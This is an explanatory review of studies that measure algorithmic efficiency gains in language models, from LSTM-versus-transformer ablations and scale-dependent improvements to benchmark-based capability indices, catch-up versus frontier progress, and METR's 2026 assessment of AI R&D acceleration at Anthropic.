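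Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if past growth continued. For a success rate of 80 percent, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. It excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research by doing the researchers' work, which could make progress much faster.

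The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute developers would need to automate all of their coding. In the model, software efficiency improves faster as AI systems take over more of the research. Software contributes more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence in most of the simulations, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated that more computing power contributed the larger share of progress in language models from 2014 to 2023.

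## Retraining old and new architectures to test the estimate

Ho and colleagues estimated an average rate from published results, and they acknowledge that their method can't reliably show what any single innovation contributed, which experiments are better suited to measure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the 2024 estimate, trained old and new designs side by side for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025; ICML 2026). They found that most innovations save little compute. The exception is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which saves more in larger training runs.

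An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to access every earlier token directly and process all the tokens of a training text at once.

### Small changes to a small transformer

In an ablation experiment, researchers swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate for each variant and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. This loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so all these models predict text badly by modern standards.

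| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each layer to normalization before it | When the network rescales its internal numbers | 1.87× |
| SGD to AdamW | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | A simple function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | How the network rescales its internal numbers | 1.09× |
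| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | How the learning rate changes during training | under 1.05× |

These gains are smaller than the literature had suggested. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing a method usually report larger gains from it than later papers that use it only for comparison.

The researchers also reverted four components at once (the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) to get a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 original. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying all the separate gains predicts 21.7.

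They attribute the shortfall to components being designed to work together. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car exaggerates how much engines have improved. This is plausible, but the size of the shortfall depends on how they measure it. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to training runs of many sizes. When the researchers compared individual training curves, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The first ratio is much closer to 3.55.

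### How the transformer's advantage grows

A 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated, so Gundlach and colleagues checked whether gains were larger in larger runs. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, using 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

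The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, which is a perplexity of 81. Extending this trend to the amount of compute used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77.

The researchers described each design by a power law, after subtracting an estimated 1.9 for the loss that even an ideal predictor would have:

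L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

| Design | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponent a determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Two designs with the same exponent differ by the same factor at every scale. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and so do a transformer trained with SGD and one trained with AdamW.

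The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. To find its disadvantage at a given scale, one sets the two losses equal:

39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C_transformer^(−0.093)

Solving for the transformer's compute gives growth of only C_LSTM^(0.067/0.093), or C_LSTM^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as C_LSTM^0.28, so a tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage (10^0.28 ≈ 1.9).

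Earlier results are mixed on whether designs differ in their exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper exponent than LSTMs, and a study of translation in which pure transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids scaled about equally well. In the 2024 study, formulas that let the exponents change over time predicted no better than the main formula, which kept them fixed. A controlled experiment is better evidence than noisy published results, at least for the sizes tested.

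The fit is precise, with a 95% interval of at most ±0.001 on each exponent. The larger risk is that the LSTM was not set up as well as it could have been. Gundlach and colleagues took most of its settings from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate the same way for every design and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

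Text length could also matter. Training adjusted the LSTM based on 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the transformers, which may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But 128 tokens is also a very short context, and Ho and colleagues point out that tests with more than 1,000 tokens might show a larger benefit from the transformer, since it is probably better at using distant text.

### From small runs to a total of 3,360

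Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain up to 2023 by multiplying their results by estimates of the gains from innovations they hadn't tested. The most important of these innovations is the mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token. Based on the literature, they assumed it gave a twofold gain at every scale.

They evaluated the product at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute for 2023 on Epoch AI's trend for notable models. The total is 3,360. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla contributes 3.7. Because the gains multiply, one compares their logarithms:

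(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 0.88

These two innovations, which both save more computing power at larger scale, therefore account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest transformer tested used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the largest LSTM used about 10^17. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times the first figure and 130,000 times the second. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget is enough to train a model of about 10 billion parameters, some 350 times the size of the largest one tested. Nobody has trained a one-layer LSTM near that scale, and a developer who tried would probably have changed the design.

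The researchers tested how much the result depends on the gap between the exponents. Changing the gap by 25 percent up or down, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. Keeping the coefficient A fixed instead gives a range from 17 to 2.16 million. This second test is less sensible because it also changes the predicted losses inside the tested range. In all these cases, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling provide most of the gain.

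The first version of the study put the total at 6,930, and the abstract listed by ICML still gives that figure. The total also depends on the compute budget chosen as the endpoint. The study's endpoint, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about one-fortieth of what DeepMind used for Gopher in 2021. At Gopher's scale, the same formulas would give a total of roughly 34,000.

Another weakness is that the product combines two incompatible scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Chinchilla scaling with constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be faulty. With those constants, doubling compute lowers the loss above the ideal by about 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the experiments with the modern transformer.

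As an average rate, the 3,360-fold gain is close to the earlier estimate. It amounts to 11.7 doublings, or one every 11 months over the period Gundlach and colleagues use, 2012 to 2023. The ends of their range, 485 and 35,860, correspond to a doubling every 15 and 9 months respectively. They compare their total with the 22,000-fold gain of Ho and colleagues as if it covered the same 11 years, although Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a 3,360-fold gain would mean a doubling every 9 months.

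The remaining difference between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of it. Gundlach and colleagues mention a comparison in which most common web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3, while the developers of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. They also left better tokenizers out of the total. But the extrapolation is so uncertain that the difference may not need an explanation.

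### Other estimates of the same two innovations

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a constant to their formula that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer by the same factor. They fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models. In this fit, the transformer lowered the loss by 4.6 percent, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute. The published version raised the compute figure to 9.6 times.

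*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the translation results from the paper that introduced the transformer. The smaller of that paper's two transformers matched or beat earlier systems with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best of those systems for English to French had used 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger transformer did about as well as a system that had used 52 times as much compute. That system was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks and uses a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy, so the figure of 52 is probably too high.

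| Source | Compared with | Scale | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Other designs, mostly recurrent | 10^22 FLOP | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Other designs, mostly recurrent | 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Hernandez and Brown | A translation network from 2014 | Translation test | 61 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Earlier translation systems | Translation test | 20 to 50 |
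| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | Compute of 2017, extrapolated | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, extrapolated | 352 |

Ho and colleagues' estimates hardly change between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP because their formula gives transformers and LSTMs the same exponents. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the formula can represent that growth only through the yearly rate of progress. This would explain why they found only a 7-fold gain from the transformer but a 22,000-fold gain from all improvements combined.

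Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing parameters and data about equally, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. Ho and colleagues found that this change gave a 2- to 4-fold gain at the scale of leading models, and Gundlach and colleagues found a 3.7-fold gain. These figures are similar, but the two studies calculated them differently, and their results diverge at larger scales.

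Ho and colleagues compared the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts for a given compute budget with the lowest loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Hoffmann formula was correct, then calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan and colleagues' advice. Their method is more consistent, because a developer who followed that advice wouldn't necessarily have got the loss that the Kaplan formula predicts.

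In this calculation, the gain is almost 1 at around 10^19 FLOP, where the two recommendations coincide. At the scale of PaLM, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives 26, compared with the 4 that Ho and colleagues found. The higher figure overstates what developers saved, because it assumes that they would have trained on fewer than 0.1 tokens per parameter at that scale, whereas PaLM's developers used 1.44. With PaLM's actual ratio, the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give a gain of just under 4.

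### A growing gain with no new algorithm

Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the compute of the old one when developers adopt it, and this advantage grows as compute to the power 0.2, somewhat lower than the 0.28 in the experiments. Suppose also that developers then make no further improvements but increase the compute for their largest runs 4.1-fold a year, close to the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. After six years, compute has grown by a factor of 4.1^6, or about 4,750. The advantage has grown by a factor of 4,750^0.2, or about 5.4, from 10-fold to 54-fold.

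| Years since adoption | Growth in compute | Advantage over the old design | Advantage over the new design at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| 4 | 283 | 31 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 54 | 1 |

A researcher who compares each year's best model with the old design will find that efficiency doubles every 30 months, while one who compares it with the new design will find no progress. Both are correct, because nobody has discovered anything since the start, yet the old design would need 54 times as much compute by the end.

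Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. In the first version of their study, they imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers of the same size. Steady progress relative to an old design therefore does not guarantee any improvement over today's models.

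The claim that "the compute needed for fixed performance halves every 8 months" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of performance and a starting algorithm. These choices would not matter if every innovation saved the same fraction of compute at every scale, as the 2024 formula assumes.

### Is the 8-month figure an artifact?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws the stronger conclusion from the experiments that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress. In his example, the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. The method would then show an extra tenfold improvement over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

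Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the choice of suitable training settings, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of 3 for the mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2, which is a guess, for any improvements they missed. He treats better data and longer contexts separately. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is far from an expert on the subject.

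His example accounts for about a third of the doublings implied by an 8-month rate, since a tenfold gain in seven years is a doubling every 25 months. The transformer's initial advantage, Chinchilla scaling and better data have to account for most of the rest. "Artifact" is also too strong a word for savings that developers would have lost by staying with LSTMs. Ho and colleagues may have measured past progress in the largest models roughly correctly, even if their result doesn't show how fast researchers were inventing things.

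There is also evidence of progress after the transformer. In the published version of the 2024 study, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months between 2019 and 2023, a reduction by a factor of about 17 in four years. Megatron-LM is itself a transformer and the level of performance is fixed, so the growing gap between transformers and LSTMs can't explain this reduction. The comparison covers few models, and better training text probably helped, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that almost nothing improved after developers switched to transformers.

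According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, the first version of the experiments implied a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it actually did. The gain was only 155-fold if every run used 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute constant therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13.

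The later version of the experiments implies slower progress. Its rounded constants give the transformer an advantage of about 26 times at 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying by 2 for the mixture of experts and 1.07 for Chinchilla scaling gives a total of about 55. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, that is a doubling every 23 months, compared with 11 months when compute grows. Nearly all of the gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so the 23-month figure is an average over uneven progress.

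Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much of the progress depends on scale, because they assumed that mixture of experts saves the same fraction of compute in runs of any size. One study that Forethought cites estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with compute. In their latest version, Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gain from newer ways of scaling these models may also increase with compute, but they exclude these methods because they came after 2023.

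### Innovations that need scale

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, proposed a similar distinction six months before Gundlach and colleagues. They call an innovation compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it brings little or no benefit until compute is high. Using published results, they classed the transformer, the mixture of experts and two changes to attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent. FlashAttention organises the attention calculation to suit the memory of graphics processors.

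The researchers then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish training. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
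|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share stored information. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Sanderson and colleagues think the results confirm their classification, because these two changes harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one.

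The support is weak. The three compute-independent changes lost about half their benefit when the model doubled in size, which doesn't fit the definition of compute-independent. Neither of the compute-dependent changes produced a gain at any size tested. The sparse attention result for the larger model is also impossible as reported. The model reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention, lower than the 3.542 of the unmodified model, so by the researchers' definition the gain must be at least 1, but they report 0.96.

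Counting operations can miss useful improvements. In the experiments, FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but left the number of operations unchanged, so its measured gain is 1, meaning no improvement. In the paper that introduced it, multi-query attention made little difference to training time but made generating text about 12 times faster.

### If computing power stopped growing

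If compute stopped growing, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop increasing, and so would the savings from Chinchilla scaling. Developers would have to rely on new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations between 2017 and 2023 whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.6, a doubling roughly every four years. The comparison with Megatron-LM suggests a much faster rate, about a doubling a year, because it also includes better data and methods that nobody has tested separately. But researchers made that progress while their budgets for experiments were growing, so it may not be a good guide either.

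Sanderson and colleagues expect progress to continue without more compute, though more slowly. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in 2.8 million processor hours under restrictions on advanced chips. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs similarly or worse. Processor hours don't directly measure the number of operations, however, and the two models had different training data. More importantly, Sanderson and colleagues themselves classify one of DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, the mixture of experts, as dependent on scale. The case shows that a developer can do well with much less compute than a rival, but DeepSeek still had far more compute than researchers did a few years earlier.

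Compute may also affect which ideas researchers find. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Sanderson's co-author Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable innovations can look useless or harmful in small experiments. He attributes perhaps 99 percent of the total gain to innovations that need scale. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress didn't slow down when only a few developers could afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many of these effects.

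Both could be right about a freeze. Companies would keep their existing large clusters, so they could go on testing ideas at that scale for years, but they could no longer discover anything that works only at the next scale up.

Forethought also gives a reason why progress could be faster than the past suggests. If each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the number of good ideas available at today's level may be largely unrelated to the number available at 10^18 FLOP. A successor to the transformer could bring a very large gain as soon as someone tried it at current scale, without any growth in compute. Past rates of progress at constant compute would then be poor evidence about future rates, which could be higher or lower.

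The rate of algorithmic progress matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years, a run at the limit would match one that used 243 times as much compute today, so the paper also recommends restricting research on algorithms. At Forethought's 13-month doubling time for constant compute, the factor would be about 25. Forethought concludes that a fixed limit would remain more effective than its supporters assume and that there is less need to restrict research. If compute keeps growing, Forethought expects restrictions on research to work badly, because larger runs make the benefits of scale-dependent methods easier to notice. For example, even a crude transformer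 would now outperform an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly fail to notice.

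## Estimates from general capability scores

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, and the data behind the 2024 study end in 2023. Measuring progress in the largest recent models requires a different metric, because perplexity on Penn Treebank and WikiText no longer suits them. Developers now put much of their effort into training after pretraining, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting the next word in these datasets. Outsiders also can't calculate perplexity without the probability a model gave to each correct token, which a company selling access to the model doesn't have to disclose.

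Benchmarks are standard tests, usually scored by the percentage of correct answers. They measure more useful skills, but each can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

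### How many tests become one score

The method gives every model m a capability C_m and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b, both on the same scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

σ is the logistic function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

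Overlap between benchmarks lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same one. In an invented example with two benchmarks, both have a slope of 2, and benchmark A has a difficulty of 1.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not tested | 1.5 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Z | not tested | 50% | 2.5 |

Model Y scores 88 percent on A, so its capability is 2.0. Its score of 27 percent on B then implies that B has a difficulty of 2.5. Model Z scores 50 percent on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, 2.5. Z is therefore one unit ahead of X, although the two have no test in common.

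Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula contains neither dates nor training compute, so a trend over time in the estimated capabilities can't come from an assumption about either.

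GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available score rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Refitting the formula 100 times, with benchmarks dropped at random each time, gave a median rate of 0.54, so the trend doesn't depend on a few particular tests.

The scores also predict METR's time horizon, a measure outside the benchmarks, fairly well. They account for about 85 percent of the variation in its logarithm, against a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

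A single number still hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Results also depend on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. These influences matter much more for an estimate of training efficiency than for a ranking, because they can raise a score without any change in training.

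### From scores to saved compute

To get from capability to algorithmic progress, the researchers assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

C_m = k ln F_m + b

The slope k measures how much a model gains from more compute when the methods stay the same. The term b measures the quality of the methods, so if two models have equal compute but different capabilities, they differ in b.

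The two are hard to separate, as they were in the 2024 study. To separate them, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within families of models that a developer had trained in different sizes with the same algorithms and data. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough results, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

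With k fixed, the researchers calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The remaining steps are short:

- Without better methods, a developer would have to raise ln F by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, to gain as much in a year.
- That is an increase in compute by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.
- A sixfold gain is log₂ 6, or 2.58, doublings a year, which makes the doubling time 12/2.58, or about 4.6 months.

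Better methods thus seem to have contributed 0.30 of the yearly 0.55 units, slightly more than half. More compute must account for the other 0.25, which at this k would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Independent measurements of growth in training compute are close to that rate. The 2024 study attributed the larger share to compute, but it covered 2014 to 2023 and looked at text prediction.

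The estimate is much less certain than this arithmetic makes it look, mainly because of k. The table gives the result for each family, with the 95% interval for the yearly gain.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 5.2 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 6.0 months |
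| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 2.8 months |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the rise in capability, and matching each unit of that rise with compute alone takes more compute. The researchers distrust the figure from LLaMA 3.1 and don't know why its slope is so low, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it. Together, the three intervals run from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50× a year, which means compute requirements halve every 2.1 months.

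Other ways of doing the calculation moved the answer too:

| Change to the analysis | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6× (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Distilled models included | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Trend in the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× (3 to 40) | 3.8 months |
| k from all models together, trend in the most capable | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 months |
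| k from all models together, trend in the most efficient | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) | 6.6 months |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× (7 to 40) | 2.8 months |

The 2.7× is close to the 2024 study's central rate, but the researchers expect it to be too low. Models with more compute tend to be newer, so a line fitted through all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. The regression in the last row also uses all the models, but it includes the release date and so gives a rate seven times as high. Fits to published results evidently still can't reliably separate the effects of compute and methods. The family-based estimate is the most defensible of the six because it is at least designed to hold the methods constant.

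Ho, Denain and colleagues describe their result as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The result is consistent, but a range from 1× to 50× would be consistent with nearly any earlier estimate. They also assumed that k stays the same over time, which rules out gains that grow with scale. They had too few leading models at different scales to test that assumption.

### Matching old capabilities with less compute

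A more direct approach does not require k. Ho, Denain and colleagues took a narrow range of capability, 0.3 units wide, and found the earliest model in it with known training compute. They then looked for later models in the same range that were trained with less compute than any earlier one. Where at least three models qualified, they fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

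| Capability range | Models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median is about 10× a year, equivalent to halving the computing power needed every 3.6 months, but the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. The samples are small, and the ranges overlap, so the ten rows are far from independent. The two very high values, 400× and 300×, come from neighbouring ranges that probably share most of their models.

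The width of the ranges is also a problem. At the average k, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of e^(0.3/0.168), or about 6, in compute. A model at the bottom of a range can therefore use a sixth of the compute of one at the top without better methods, a difference as large as the main estimate for a year of progress.

Comparing models released close together can produce absurd rates of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. The fivefold gap reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of algorithmic progress.

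The researchers also estimated how fast capability rose when training compute was held roughly constant. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 in the main analysis. Each estimate was based on 3 to 10 models.

In December 2025 Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar method and estimated 16× to 60× a year. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each capability level he considered, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute on a logarithmic scale to find how fast the compute needed for that level fell.

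The two ends of Scher's range come from two ways of summarising those rates. The median is 16× a year, so compute requirements would halve four times a year, or once every 3 months. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights he chose by judgement, gives about 60× a year, or nearly six halvings, one about every 2 months.

A few very steep lines raise an average more than a median. The ten rates in the table above show the same effect, with a median of 10× and an average on a logarithmic scale of 15×. Weights chosen by judgement also lead to disagreement, because someone who trusts the steep lines less will get a lower figure from the same models. The 16× is the safer summary of Scher's analysis, though it depends just as much on outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies used.

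### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that an earlier model had reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models of their time. For their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues measured it as the yearly rise in b among leading models, then converted that rise into a saving in compute.

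The two rates would be equal if every improvement saved the same fraction of compute at every scale and the records included all the compute behind each model. Neither condition holds very well, and several practices make it easier to catch up with existing models than to surpass them.

Distillation is the clearest case. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then uses that model's answers to train a small one with 10^23 FLOP. If a model as good as the small one used to take 10^24 FLOP, comparing only the final training runs shows a tenfold reduction in compute. But the small model could not have existed without the large one, and the two together took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. The reduction is real and useful for a developer that has the large model anyway, but it doesn't help in training a model better than any that exists, because there is no better model to learn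 from.

For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues left the distilled models they could identify out of their main analysis. Companies often don't disclose how they trained a model, and even leading models may have been partly distilled. The researchers say OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

Better data can have the same effect. A developer may use an existing model to select good text or write new exercises for the next one, and the final training run doesn't include the computation this takes. Part of the gain still counts as pretraining efficiency, but how much is unknown because it is unclear how much model-written text developers have used recently.

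Training after pretraining also improves models well behind the frontier. A developer can train a year-old pretrained model to reason through mathematics problems, after which it can match a much larger model on a mathematics benchmark. Reaching that score then takes far less compute, even though pretraining has not become more efficient.

The frontier estimate of 6× a year also includes gains of this kind, since every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Over two and a half years, 6× a year compounds to a factor of about 88. If the move to reasoning models brought a single tenfold gain, as Epoch AI's rough estimate for science and mathematics suggests, everything else contributed a factor of 8.8, which is 2.4× a year or a doubling every 9.5 months. This crude calculation removes most of the apparent conflict with the 2024 study's estimate of 8 months.

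Companies could also be training their models for the tests. To check, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. A gap this large could easily have arisen by chance. This comparison can't detect any practice that raises results on all tests of a similar type, including those that companies don't report.

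Catch-up rates are the right measure of how soon a smaller developer could reproduce today's abilities, but they are of little use for estimating how much further a leading company could get with its present computing power. Scher's 60× and the 2024 study's 2.8× therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that pretraining methods began improving twenty times as fast after 2023.

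### METR's findings at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine some company records that outsiders lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether the company's models are improving faster than before and whether AI is the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models.

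METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is an overall judgement that also draws on interviews, surveys and internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a simpler version of the finding, that benchmark progress in the past year equalled that of the two years before it.

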